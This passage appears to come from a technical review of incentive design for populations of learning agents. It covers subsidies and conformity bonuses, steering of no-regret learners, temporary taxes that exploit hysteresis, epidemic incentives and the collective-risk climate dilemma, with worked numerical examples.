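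Zino and colleagues simulated both bonuses in a coordination game where 70 per cent of the population started on the wrong strategy. With the conformity bonus, the population reached the target sooner, but the bonus peaked much higher. The comparison is not quite fair, because they let the conformity bonus adapt seven times as fast. Still, they sensibly suggest rewarding early adopters first, then rewarding joint adoption once there are enough adopters to meet one another.

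The choice matters more in the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors earn 1 more than cooperators at every state. Near full cooperation, cooperators rarely meet defectors, so an innovation bonus of any constant size adds almost nothing to their average payoff, and a lone defector still gains nearly 1. Cooperators receive the conformity bonus at nearly every meeting. A designer who can change only one payoff and wants everybody to cooperate must therefore change the payoff for mutual cooperation.

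A conformity bonus of *g* turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which cooperation spreads once the share of cooperators exceeds 1/*g*. This threshold is 50 per cent with a bonus of 2 and 5 per cent with a bonus of 20. The controller raises the bonus for as long as anyone defects, so the threshold keeps falling until the share of cooperators exceeds it. As before, the bonus has to grow quickly enough to overtake the decline in cooperation. This version of the rule never lowers the bonus, so the bonus may end up much larger than necessary. Zino and colleagues suggest adding a term that makes it decay.

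However, they prove that no controller of this type can both bring every mixed population to a target and then withdraw the bonus, unless the target is already stable without it. All-A in the two-standards game is stable without the bonus, but full cooperation is not, so each cooperator must keep receiving more than 1. The designer can fund this with an equal levy on everyone, which leaves the incentive to cooperate unchanged.

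A designer may also want a mixture that the population would not hold by itself, such as 80 per cent cooperation. Here an innovation bonus works, and the rule is simple:

*φ* = *p*(*y* − *ŷ*),

where *y* is the share of defectors, *ŷ* is the target for that share and *p* sets the speed of adjustment. In the prisoner's dilemma the bonus settles at 1/*ŷ*. For 20 per cent defectors it is 5, and since a cooperator collects it in a fifth of meetings, its average value is exactly the 1 that cooperators would otherwise lack. For 1 per cent defectors it is 100. The required bonus grows without limit as the target approaches full cooperation, which is why an innovation bonus can never quite get there.

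The shape of *φ* matters. In simulations, the population approached the target smoothly under a slow controller (*p* = 0.1). Under a fast one (*p* = 2), it arrived sooner but overshot and oscillated, and the bonus peaked higher. When Zino and colleagues used the cube of the gap, so that the controller barely reacted to small gaps, the population settled some distance from the target. They have proofs for mixed targets in dominance games and in games like hawk-dove, but not in coordination games.

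### Steering without a surplus or a deficit

If the designer knows every payoff, the population can finance its own move. In the controller of Siththaranjan and Tomlin, each user of strategy *i* receives

*k*ᵢ = *λ*(*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)/*x*ᵢ − (*F*ᵢ − *F̄*),

where *z*ᵢ is the strategy's target share, *F*ᵢ is its payoff and *F̄* is the population average. Subtracting *F*ᵢ − *F̄* cancels whatever advantage or disadvantage the strategy currently has. What remains is

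d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *λ*(*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ),

so every share moves straight to its target, and the gap halves every 0.69/*λ* units of time. The payments add up to zero across the population, because both the gaps *z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ and the payoff differences, weighted by shares, do. The formula divides by *x*ᵢ, which is why the target must keep some users of every strategy.

Suppose the planner wants to raise A's share from 10 to 90 per cent. With *λ* = 1, each user of B initially pays 0.96 and each user of A receives 8.63. The population passes the one-third threshold after 0.34 units of time. But a user of B initially earns only 0.90 from the game, which is less than the payment. With *λ* = 0.1, each user of B initially pays 0.16, and the population takes 3.4 units of time to reach the threshold. In this game a sensible planner would stop intervening at the threshold. Holding the population at exactly 90 per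 cent would mean taxing users of A for ever, since A would otherwise spread to everybody.

Siththaranjan and Tomlin measure cost by adding up the squares of the payments until the population is close to its target. They show that this cost rises at most in proportion to *λ*, while the time needed falls as 1/*λ*. Their result differs from the earlier calculation, in which the faster subsidy was cheaper, because they square the payments. Paying twice as much for half as long costs the same money but doubles the sum of squares. If the designer of the subsidy for A also squared the payment per user, the cheapest surplus would be about 0.45, not the largest one available. Plain totals suit a designer who cares only about the budget, but squares are more appropriate where large payments do disproportionate harm, as they would to the users of B who lose their whole income. *Efficiency of cooperation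 incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) also squares total spending to calculate the cheapest schedule of rewards and penalties for reaching a given level of cooperation by a given date.

Speed also protects against mistakes. If the planner misjudges payoffs by up to *ε*, the population ends up within about *ε*/*λ* of the target. Suppose the planner in the example thinks that users of A earn 0.1 more than they do. With *λ* = 1 the population settles at 89 per cent instead of 90, but with *λ* = 0.1 it settles at 68. (Siththaranjan and Tomlin also state that convergence is exact whenever *λ* exceeds *ε*. The example is a counterexample, because a gap remains even though *λ* is ten times the error.)

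They consider traffic the most suitable application because road authorities have plenty of data for estimating payoffs. In their simulation of three parallel routes, the distribution of drivers moved in a straight line from each of three starting points to an equal split. *Feedback Linearization for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) uses the same technique to stop cycling. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, the striker's and goalkeeper's strategies oscillate under the replicator equation, and the controller cancels the terms that cause this and brings both players to equilibrium. Both controllers rely on agents following the replicator equation, because the payments cancel only that equation's terms.

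### When behaviour drives an epidemic

A health authority wants people to take precautions because of the effect on infections, which have dynamics of their own. In an epidemic population game, each person chooses among strategies that differ in private cost and in how much they spread the disease. The average transmission rate *B* depends on these choices. Infected people recover, are immune for a while and then become susceptible again. If behaviour stayed the same, the infected share of the population would settle at

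*I* = *η*(1 − *σ*/*B*),

where, ignoring births, *σ* is the daily recovery rate and *η* is the fraction of each bout of infection and immunity that a person spends infectious.

Suppose an infection lasts 10 days and immunity lasts 100, so *η* is about 0.09. Taking precautions reduces a person's contribution to *B* from 0.25 to 0.15 and costs them the equivalent of 0.2 a day. An authority that can afford 0.1 per person per day can compensate half the population for taking precautions. The infected share of the population then settles at 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent if nobody takes precautions and 3 per cent if everybody does.

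A constant reward might eventually produce this result, but infections that start low tend to rise above their final level before settling. The authority therefore needs a guarantee that covers the whole path. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero only at the target and never increases. In these games it has three parts: how far infection and immunity are from the levels that current behaviour would eventually produce, how far the transmission rate is from its target, and how much people could still gain by switching strategy.

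The last part is the difficult one, because changing the rewards creates new gains from switching. The method works for revision rules with a property called *δ*-passivity. With *p*ᵢ as the net payoff of strategy *i*, the unrealised gains can rise no faster than

Σᵢ (d*p*ᵢ/d*t*)(d*x*ᵢ/d*t*).

The designer sets d*p*ᵢ/d*t* so that this sum cancels any increase that changing behaviour causes in the other two parts, which keeps the total from rising.

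Unlike a rule based on case numbers, the resulting rule responds to where infections are heading. Other things equal, it shifts rewards towards safer strategies when few people are infected but the population's behaviour would let infections climb, and it relaxes when infections are high but behaviour is already cautious enough to bring them down. Because the Lyapunov function never exceeds its initial value, it also gives an upper bound on infections at every later time.

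*Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to people who misjudge the rewards and costs, for instance according to the logit rule, and shows how to estimate the amount of this noise from data. Noise can make a small budget more effective. In the example, people who judge exactly take precautions only if the reward covers the full cost of 0.2. With a logit noise level of 0.1, a reward of 0.1 persuades 27 per cent of people, twice as many as the same spending would persuade if everyone judged exactly. The paper also derives an upper limit on what the authority must spend at any one time, so the authority can weigh a lower peak in infections against a higher peak in spending.

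*Incentive Designs for Learning Agents to Stabilize Coupled Exogenous Systems* (Certório, Martins and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach beyond epidemics, for example to hosts and parasites. The payment depends on the state of the outside system and on the gap between actual and desired behaviour, and it returns to a chosen long-run level as both settle. The designer does not need to know the revision rule, as long as it is *δ*-passive and meets Sandholm's two conditions, positive correlation and rest only at equilibrium.

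Their theorem requires that the outside system would settle at a single level if behaviour were held constant. The resource in Parvinen and Dieckmann's model does not meet this condition, because under the same harvesting it may either persist or die out, depending on how much of it is left. The method is therefore not guaranteed to work for a fishery or forest that could be depleted beyond recovery.

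Certório and colleagues also note that the replicator equation, which models imitation, is not *δ*-passive, so their guarantee does not cover populations of imitators. The proofs of Zino and colleagues and of Siththaranjan and Tomlin apply only to such populations. A designer therefore has to find out whether the population imitates before choosing between the methods.

### Agents with vanishing regret

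Computer scientists often make the weaker assumption that a learning agent's regret vanishes, without specifying how the agent revises its strategy. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is how much more the best single strategy would have earned over those rounds, given what everybody else did, than the agent actually earned. Regret vanishes if the average regret per round shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Many standard algorithms keep total regret to about √*T*, so after 10,000 rounds an agent would be only about 0.01 per round behind the best fixed strategy.

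*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* considers a mediator who knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret. The mediator watches them play and can add to their payoffs but not subtract from them. It wants the players to spend nearly all their time at a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks to zero.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every length of play. Two players might use standard B whenever the mediator's offered payments leave it an equilibrium, and otherwise play something that earns them a substantial payment. Each round in which they earn such a payment uses up part of the budget, so the number of these rounds is limited. After that the players stay at B, and their total regret remains within the limit of about √*T*. In a long enough game, they therefore play the wrong equilibrium in almost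 every round.

The imitators needed only a single outlay of 0.40, because imitation completed the move to A once A's share had passed one third. But vanishing regret does not rule out a return to B, where each player would again have nothing to regret. The mediator pays more in this case because the guarantee has to cover every way of learning that the assumption allows.

The payments can nevertheless become small on average. In a scaled version of the two-standards game, two users of A earn 1 each, two users of B earn 1/2 each and a mismatched pair earns nothing. The mediator promises to pay 1 to any player who chooses A when the other chooses B. Choosing A now earns 1 whatever the other player does, while choosing B earns at most 1/2. Both players learn to choose A, so they no longer mismatch and the mediator pays nothing.

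In other games, a player may lose nothing by leaving the target equilibrium, so compensation alone gives no reason to stay. The mediator then adds a small bonus *α* for playing the target strategy. A player whose regret per round is about *T*^(−1/2) can spend at most about *T*^(−1/2)/*α* of the time elsewhere. The average payment is roughly

*α* + *T*^(−1/2)/*α*,

which is the bonus plus the cost of compensating players for others' departures. It is lowest when *α* = *T*^(−1/4), and at that value both the payment and the time away from the target shrink as *T*^(−1/4). Leaving out constants that depend on the game, this gives 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, and halving it takes 16 times as many. The two-standards game does not need the bonus, so the same reasoning gives the faster rate of *T*^(−1/2).

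The rate also depends on what the mediator can observe. In a game with several moves, such as poker, a player's strategy covers situations that may never arise. If the mediator sees the complete strategies, the rate is still *T*^(−1/4). If it sees only the moves that players make, Zhang and colleagues can guarantee only a rate of *T*^(−1/8), at which halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. The limit on payments in each round must also grow in proportion to *T*^(1/8).

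They use a stag hunt in which players move one after another to prove that no constant limit on payments would work in every such game. The mediator could simply pay each hunter who chooses stag, but it would still owe that payment after everybody had switched to stag. To avoid this, it can pay only when a hunter chooses stag and the next one chooses hare. With *n* players, that situation comes up so rarely that the payment must be roughly proportional to *n*.

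Payments alone cannot lead these learners to every equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their moves match and lose 1 if they don't, and the mediator wants them to randomise. Players who settle on a matching pair have no regret, and making every such pair unattractive takes payments that never shrink towards zero. If the mediator can also privately recommend a move to each player, it can steer them towards following its recommendations. The method then works again and reaches a much wider range of outcomes, including correlated equilibria.

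### Learning the payoffs while steering

So far the mediator has known what the players want. Zhang and colleagues relax this assumption only on the mediator's side, by having it calculate the best equilibrium during play instead of in advance. This achieves a rate of *T*^(−1/6) when the mediator sees complete strategies.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a principal can learn the payoffs of any agents whose average regret vanishes over time by varying payments and signals and observing how they respond, without knowing which algorithms they use. Payments can therefore be used to learn agents' preferences as well as to change their behaviour. This extends the work of Canyakmaz and colleagues, who estimated the revision rule but assumed that the designer already knew the payoffs.

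*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) combines the two tasks, with a mediator that uses some rounds to learn payoffs and the others to steer players, improving its recommendations as its estimates improve. As the number of rounds grows, the average payment shrinks to zero, as do the players' departures from the recommendations and any shortfall from the best equilibrium available without payments. Total payments may still grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of rounds. This guarantee is reasonable for automated markets, where agents may play millions of rounds, but weak for a public policy that people revisit once a year.

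Designers can also steer players by means other than payments. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) supplements payments with information, which a mediator releases under a policy fixed before the players respond. Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, replace payments with beliefs. A coordinator gives each player an assumption about how the others will react, chosen so that acting on it leads to the target. At the target, these assumptions correctly predict what the others do, so no player has evidence against them. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* examines what one participant can achieve by choosing only its own moves, and notes that changing other people's payoffs requires an authority that many would-be designers lack.

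### Stopping, delay and anticipation

When payments stop, the original game returns, and a state that depended solely on them can collapse quickly. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation in a population of imitators falls from 90 per cent to below one half after 2.2 units of time. Likewise, if an authority stopped paying people to take precautions, infections would return to their former level.

Delayed data can make a good controller harmful. Under the innovation bonus aimed at 80 per cent cooperation, small deviations always die out if the designer has up-to-date information, though with oscillations if *p* is above 1. If the designer sees old data, the bonus keeps rising after enough people have started to cooperate and keeps falling after too many have stopped. The oscillations grow instead of shrinking once the data are more than about 6.9 units of time old for *p* = 1, or 3.1 for *p*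 = 2. Adjustment therefore needs to be slow when measurement is slow, even though faster adjustment reduces cost for imitators and limits the damage from misjudged payoffs. The epidemic rule has a further practical problem because it uses current behaviour and immunity as well as current infections, and a health authority may have only rough estimates of behaviour and immunity.

These controllers also assume that agents respond to present or past payoffs and not to what they expect the designer to do next. If switching is free and reversible, a small agent loses little by ignoring the designer's future changes. But if switching to A costs money, and agents know that the bonus will rise until enough of them have switched, they have a reason to wait.

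An agent large enough to affect the population state has a stronger reason to stay on B. Under the subsidy 1 − 3*x* + *e*, a user of A receives 1 − *x* + *e* in total and a user of B receives 1 − *x*, so everybody's income falls as *x* rises towards the threshold. Suppose a company controls 10 per cent of the population. Moving all its agents from B to A gains each of them *e* but also raises *x* by 0.1, which lowers each agent's income by 0.1. While the subsidy lasts, the company does better by keeping them all on B unless *e* is greater than 0.1. In general, the surplus *e* has to exceed the largest company's share of the population, unless that company is patient enough to take into account the benefits of everyone using A.

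A rule that adjusts payments mechanically is a kind of learner, and an opponent who plans ahead can exploit it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) shows that some simple learning rules withstand such an opponent in repeated auctions. It notes that in general games a learner needs low swap regret to do so, which is a stricter standard than ordinary regret. A learner has low swap regret if it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used the first. None of the feedback rules for subsidies and bonuses has such a guarantee, so a designer who faces a few large players should not rely on proofs about a crowd of small ones.

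## Using a temporary intervention to leave a bad equilibrium

The subsidies in the previous section favour one option over another, and a designer may lack the authority or political support to do that. The designer can instead temporarily tax everyone's earnings at the same rate, whichever option they choose. The choice then matters less to people, so they make it less carefully and experiment more. If the inferior state cannot survive this extra experimentation, the population moves to the better state and stays there after the tax ends.

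Two ideas from mathematics explain how a short intervention can have a permanent effect. A bifurcation is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour when one of its settings changes smoothly, for instance because a resting state disappears. Hysteresis means a system's state depends on its past as well as its current settings. Suppose a ball sits in one of two hollows in a tray, and somebody slowly tilts the tray. At some angle the hollow no longer holds the ball, and it rolls into the other one (a bifurcation). Levelling the tray does not bring the ball back (hysteresis).

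### Taxing both standards

Suppose that people choose between the two standards by the logit rule with noise level *η*. A's share *x* stops changing when

ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = (3*x* − 1)/*η*.

At an ordinary noise level of 0.2, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable states, one with 0.75 per cent of the population using A and the other with nearly everybody using it. The third, at 26.5 per cent, is the threshold between them. A population that starts with B therefore stays with it.

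A tax at rate *τ* leaves people with a fraction 1 − *τ* of their payoffs. Under the logit rule, this has the same effect as raising the noise level from *η* to *η*/(1 − *τ*). With more noise, more people try A, which makes A more useful to others. As the noise increases, the low resting state rises and the threshold falls until they meet. At that point, the two sides of the resting-state equation also have equal slopes, so the noise level equals 3*x*(1 − *x*). Solving both conditions shows that they meet when 12 per cent of people use A and the noise level is about 0.32. Above that noise level, the low state no longer exists, and the population moves to A from any starting point.

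Raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.32 requires a tax of about 38 per cent. When the tax ends, the threshold returns to 26.5 per cent, but by then nearly everybody uses A. The designer can return the revenue in equal shares without affecting anyone's choice, as with Sandholm's road charges.

A tax just above the critical rate takes a long time to work, because A's share rises very slowly around 12 per cent. If people reconsider once per unit of time on average, a 40 per cent tax takes about 15 units to bring A's share past 26.5 per cent, after which the designer can remove the tax. A 60 per cent tax takes about 2.4 units.

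The critical tax rate also depends on how noisy people's choices already are. It is 69 per cent if the ordinary noise level is 0.1 and 97 per cent if it is 0.01. If people make no mistakes, no tax below 100 per cent works, because the tax can only multiply noise that already exists. Imitators who follow the replicator equation also stay in the bad equilibrium, because the tax slows them down but leaves their threshold at one third.

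### Removing a wasteful technology

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, proved that this method works for a general class of technology choices. ("Catastrophe" here is the mathematical term for a sudden jump.) In their main model, a technology is worth more to each user when more people use it. Either technology is worth 1 to each user when everyone uses it, but the wasteful one also costs each of its users *γ*. With *x* now the wasteful technology's share, its advantage over the other is 2*x* − (1 + *γ*), so without noise it persists in any population where *x* is above (1 + *γ*)/2.

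Every *γ* between 0 and 1 has exactly one critical noise level, which is below 1/2. This level falls as the cost disadvantage grows. The designer raises the noise above the critical level, waits for the population to settle, and then lets the noise fall again.

In their illustration, the wasteful technology's share declines gradually to 69 per cent as the noise rises, then drops to 15 per cent when the noise passes the critical level. It falls to zero once the noise is gone. So the switch begins when the efficient technology has only 31 per cent of the population. These figures imply a cost disadvantage of about 0.04 and a critical noise level of about 0.43. If ordinary noise were 0.2, the tax would have to exceed 53 per cent.

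The theorem assumes zero noise at the start and end. This fits a designer who controls exploration directly but not one who relies on a tax, for the reason given above. The method still works with some ordinary noise, although a few people will keep using the wasteful technology.

Two further theorems show how far the result depends on the model. In the first, an outside influence shifts the difference in payoffs by an amount that can vary with the population state, and an adversary may even choose it. The method still works if this amount is always smaller than both *γ* and 1 − *γ*. This guarantee is useful when one technology is much cheaper than the other, but in the illustration it covers shifts only up to about 0.04.

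The second theorem allows the total value of a technology to grow as its share raised to any power greater than 1. The main model uses the square. Leonardos and colleagues state that a noise level of 1/2 is always enough, but they give a proof only for whole-number powers, and the claim is slightly too strong for some powers between 2 and 3. For example, with a power of 2.5 and a cost disadvantage of 0.005, the wasteful technology can still hold a majority at a noise level of 1/2. A level of about 0.53 is enough for every power in that range.

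They suggest using the method to move cryptocurrencies from proof of work to proof of stake. Under proof of work, the system behind Bitcoin, computers use large amounts of electricity competing to add transactions to the record. Proof of stake avoids most of this by giving that role to people who put up some of the currency. They would tax exchanges between any cryptocurrency and ordinary money for a limited time. The tax would hit proof of work harder, because it would reduce miners' revenue but not their electricity bills. That should make the switch easier, though it weakens the claim that the tax treats both technologies alike. Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, moved to proof of stake in 2022 without a tax, through a coordinated software upgrade.

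### Taxing players at different rates

As early as 2010, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues showed in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* that gradually changing two players' tax rates and then restoring them can leave both players better off. Some sequences of tax changes benefit both players at every step, but in others one player loses at first and may demand compensation. The designer could fund this compensation with a bond that both players repay later.

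*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) works out when such a "hysteresis mechanism" can reach the best equilibrium of a game between two players, or between two large populations. In the paper's example, the players earn 10 and 2 if both choose the first option, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The ordinary noise level is 1, and the players start close to the second option. The designer taxes the second player at 50 per cent throughout and raises the first player's tax from zero to 80 per cent, which leaves only one resting state. When the first player's tax returns to zero, that player chooses the first option 99.7 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, a tax of just over 34 per cent on the first player would have been enough.

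The outcome depends on the second player's tax. If it were below about 31 per cent, raising and then lowering the first player's tax would leave both players at the second option. Moving between the two equilibria also raises the players' combined payoff from 9 to 12 but lowers the second player's from 4 to 2. A designer who cares only about the total might accept this, but the second player has good reason to object.

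Yang and colleagues also identify when the mechanism cannot work. If both players have more to lose by deviating alone from one equilibrium than from the other, raising and lowering the taxes can take them to the first equilibrium but never to the second, even if the second is better. Yang and colleagues propose the same approach for tumours, where a temporary treatment might shift the balance between cells that rely on oxygen and cells that can do without it.

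### When the same tax does harm

The tax can also destroy a good equilibrium. Suppose that two users of A earn 3 each, a user of A who meets a user of B earns nothing, and B always earns 2. Everybody does best if everybody uses A, but A now spreads only if its share is above two thirds. With *y* as B's share, the population rests when

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = (3*y* − 1)/*η*.

This is the earlier equation with A and B exchanged, so the earlier numbers apply with the same exchange. At a noise level of 0.2, a population can stay with more than 99 per cent using A. A uniform tax above 38 per cent moves nearly everyone to B, and they remain there after it ends, earning 2 each instead of 3. Taxing them again does not help, because more noise removes the A state, not the B state.

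Very noisy choices split the population almost evenly between the two options. As the noise falls, people move towards whichever option has the higher payoff at an even split. This is A in the original game, where A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, and B in the new one, where A earns 1.5 and B earns 2. Game theorists call the equilibrium in which everyone uses this option risk-dominant, because the option is the safer choice for someone with no idea what others will do. A designer should therefore use a uniform tax only if the target is both the better state and the safer choice.

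*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that there is no limit to how much a population can gain or lose in this way. For example, suppose two users of A earn 100 each when they meet, a user of A who meets a user of B loses 100, and a user of B always earns 1. Each user earns a hundred times as much when everyone uses A as when everyone uses B, but B is the safer choice.

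A temporary increase in exploration can cause the same harm without a tax. In one of their simulations, two Q-learners start out hunting stag, explore more for a time, then explore less again and end up hunting hare permanently. Raising and then lowering exploration is an ordinary way to train learning programs, so somebody could cause this collapse without intending to change the equilibrium. When both agents prefer the same equilibrium, sufficient exploration by just one of them is enough to change the equilibrium. When they prefer different ones, the result depends on how much each explores and when.

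Attachment to the old option can also reverse the result. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) adds a cost *κ* to choosing anything other than the default. In the two-standards game with B as the default, A is still the safer choice only if *κ* is below 0.5. The limit is much lower if the tax reduces people's earnings but not this cost, because the cost then grows relative to earnings as the tax rises. At an ordinary noise level of 0.2, every uniform tax fails once *κ* exceeds about 0.14. A tax on users of B alone still works if it exceeds about 0.27 + *κ*.

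If the better option is the riskier one, the designer can try to remove the risk. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, proposes two ways to do this for internet improvements such as more secure routing and IPv6, which provides more addresses. Early adopters pay for these technologies but gain little until others follow.

One proposal is insurance that repays slightly more than the cost of adopting if too few others adopt. Buying the insurance is then better than staying with the old technology. The insurer pays nothing once everybody adopts, as with the mediator's promise in the previous section. In the game above, promising 2.1 to any user of A who meets a user of B would make A the better choice whatever share of the population uses it. However, people will believe the promise only if the insurer has enough money to keep it.

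The other proposal is a vote in which a yes commits people to adopt only if everybody votes yes. Nobody loses by voting yes, so the population can drift towards agreement. But everybody voting no is still an equilibrium, and in a large population a single holdout can block the change.

### Whether taxed agents explore more

The method depends on the assumption that people choose more randomly when less is at stake. This is plausible if choosing carefully takes effort. A firm may spend months comparing two suppliers when the difference is worth a million pounds, but not when it is worth a thousand. Wolpert and colleagues interpret the logit rule as a balance between the payoff from a good choice and the effort of working it out.

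They also note that they derived the rule from principles of prediction, not from data on how people behave. Researchers have often fitted it successfully to laboratory experiments, but a good fit at one level of payoffs does not show that the noise stays constant when payoffs change. If people judge options by percentage differences, a uniform tax does not affect their choices. A firm that has lost 40 per cent of its income may also become more cautious and stop experimenting, which would strengthen the lock-in.

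The assumption is easier to check for learning programs. A Q-learner that uses raw rewards will explore more under the tax, but one that first rescales its rewards to a standard range will not. Their operator can avoid the problem by raising the exploration rate directly. Leonardos and colleagues leave laboratory and field tests of their mechanism to future work. A useful experiment would first tax both options in a coordination game and measure whether people switch more often, then try to move them to another equilibrium.

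### If the designer is mistaken

If a population is stuck at the worse state and the designer wrongly believes the better one is safer, the tax fails but does little harm, because the population stays where it was. Taxing a population whose current state is better but riskier is a more serious mistake, because the tax could move it to the worse state. The designer might do this after misjudging which state is better, or while taxing the industry for another reason, such as raising revenue. A general tax also affects every coordination problem in the industry, so it could free firms from a poor technical standard while destroying a valuable habit of sharing safety information.

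Raising the tax gradually gives the designer time to stop. In both versions of the game, removing the tax before it reaches 38 per cent returns the population to its original state. Even above that rate, the change is reversible until the option that began as the minority passes 26.5 per cent. But the designer cannot tell from the shares whether to stop, because the minority option grows from under 1 per cent to 12 per cent before the jump whether it is better or worse. A trial with separate groups would be more informative. Comparing groups that each use only one option shows which state has the higher payoff, and a group split evenly between the options shows which choice is safer.

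Wolpert and colleagues warn that an outside disturbance may push a population over such a tipping point if it is already close, and that restoring the old conditions may not bring it back. They suggest that society should sometimes stay well away from the tipping point, even if this lowers total welfare. In the riskier game, a tax of only 7 per cent would make a population with an ordinary noise level of 0.3 lose the better state. A designer could protect the population by paying everybody a bonus in proportion to their earnings, funded by an equal levy. If the noise stays constant as payoffs change, doubling the payoffs halves its effect.

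## Rewards and penalties when everyone shares the risk of disaster

The collective-risk dilemma is the usual model of a group trying to prevent a shared disaster, and climate change is the standard example. Each member decides whether to pay towards prevention. If enough members pay, everyone is safe, including those who paid nothing. If too few pay, everyone will probably lose whatever they have left.

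### The original experiment

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six, gave each student 40 euros and had them play ten rounds. In each round, a student could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account reached 120 euros by the end, the students kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

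| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | Expected money if everyone pays a fair share | Expected money if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The students were right not to pay when the risk was 10 per cent. When it was 90 per cent, reaching the target was worth far more to each of them than it cost, yet half of the groups narrowly missed it. So knowing about a serious danger does not always lead a group to prevent it. Talking may help groups do so. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a later experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although this had no effect on committed free riders.

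### When contributing pays

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) turned the game into an evolutionary model. Players from a large population meet in random groups of *N*, and each contributes either a fraction *c* of their wealth or nothing. If a group has fewer than *M* contributors, its members lose everything with probability *r*. Players then tend to copy those who did better.

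A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly *M* − 1 of the other players contribute. When a share *x* of the population contributes, the probability of this is

Γ(*x*) = C(*N* − 1, *M* − 1) *x*^(*M*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*N*−*M*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* players from *n*. Contributing pays if *r*Γ(*x*) is greater than *c*.

Suppose a group of six needs three contributions to prevent disaster. Each contribution costs 10 per cent of a player's wealth, and if the group falls short, its members lose everything with a probability of 90 per cent. If a fraction *x* of the population contributes, a player's chance of being the decisive third contributor is 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³, and contributing pays if 0.9 times this chance exceeds 0.1. When half of the population contributes, the chance is 0.31, so contributing pays. When only a tenth contributes, the chance is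 0.07, and a contributor gives up 10 per cent of their wealth for an expected benefit of 6.6 per cent. A penalty of about 3.4 per cent of wealth for not contributing would make up the difference.

Costs and benefits balance when 13 per cent of the population contributes and again at 72 per cent. Contributions die out if the share starts below 13 per cent, but otherwise it settles at 72 per cent, where most groups have more contributors than they need and one more seldom matters. A designer could use a feedback rule like the earlier subsidy for standard A, with a penalty that starts just above 10 per cent of wealth when almost nobody contributes and falls to zero once the share has passed 13 per cent.

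However, the formula slightly misstates the game. Santos and Pacheco describe players as losing the wealth they have left, but the formula subtracts the contribution from contributors' payoffs even when the disaster would have taken that money anyway. Correcting this makes contributing cheaper when failure is likely. In the example, the threshold falls from 13 to about 4 per cent, while the upper resting state hardly moves. The 3.4 per cent penalty is therefore correct for the published model but unnecessary under the game's stated rules.

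### How safe the stable state is

Even when 72 per cent of players contribute, about 5 per cent of groups have too few contributors, and nearly all of those groups lose everything. A player who takes part 14 times has roughly an even chance of suffering at least one disaster. That risk might be acceptable for a recurring local loss, but not for an existential catastrophe.

Too few people contribute because a decisive contribution protects all six players, but each contributor considers only their own benefit. Sandholm's price would correct this by charging each free rider for the expected loss to the other five, which is 5 × 0.9Γ(*x*). The population would then settle at 86 per cent contributing, which maximises average wealth, and disaster would strike about one group in 280. The threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. But as in Bandhu and Lahkar's investment model, the price is zero when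 nobody contributes, so the designer would still need another way to get contributions started. A designer who also counts losses beyond the players' own wealth, such as the future that human extinction would destroy, should charge more.

The model also lets players who have lost everything rejoin the population and copy others who did better, which nobody could do after a real existential catastrophe. The designer would therefore have to act on an estimate of the risk rather than rely on people to learn from the disaster.

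Whether people contribute also depends on how likely they think a disaster is. A player's chance of being decisive is never more than 0.35 in the example, so contributing is never worthwhile for players who believe the risk is below 29 per cent. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) notes that most models treat perceived risk as fixed, although it is likely to change as countries change their policies. If years without a disaster convinced people that the risk was under 29 per cent, contributions would collapse even though the danger remained.

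### Group size and uncertain thresholds

Santos and Pacheco find that small groups cooperate more, because each member is more likely to be decisive. Suppose disaster is certain unless at least half of a group contributes, and contributing costs 10 per cent of a member's wealth. In groups of four, members do better by contributing when between about 4 and 80 per cent of the population contributes. In groups of 48, that range narrows to between about 45 and 53 per cent.

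They suggest that several local climate agreements may therefore work better than a world summit. But each group in their model has its own target and suffers its own disaster. All countries share one atmosphere, so small agreements prevent a global disaster only if their combined targets are high enough.

In a finite population, players can also cross the threshold through mistakes. Santos and Pacheco simulated 50 players who occasionally changed strategy at random. When the risk was high, contributors were in the majority most of the time, whatever the starting point. Linking the players in a network where a few belong to many groups increased contributions further.

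So far the players have known how many contributions they need. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups that knew where a dangerous threshold was almost always avoided it, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure where the threshold was.

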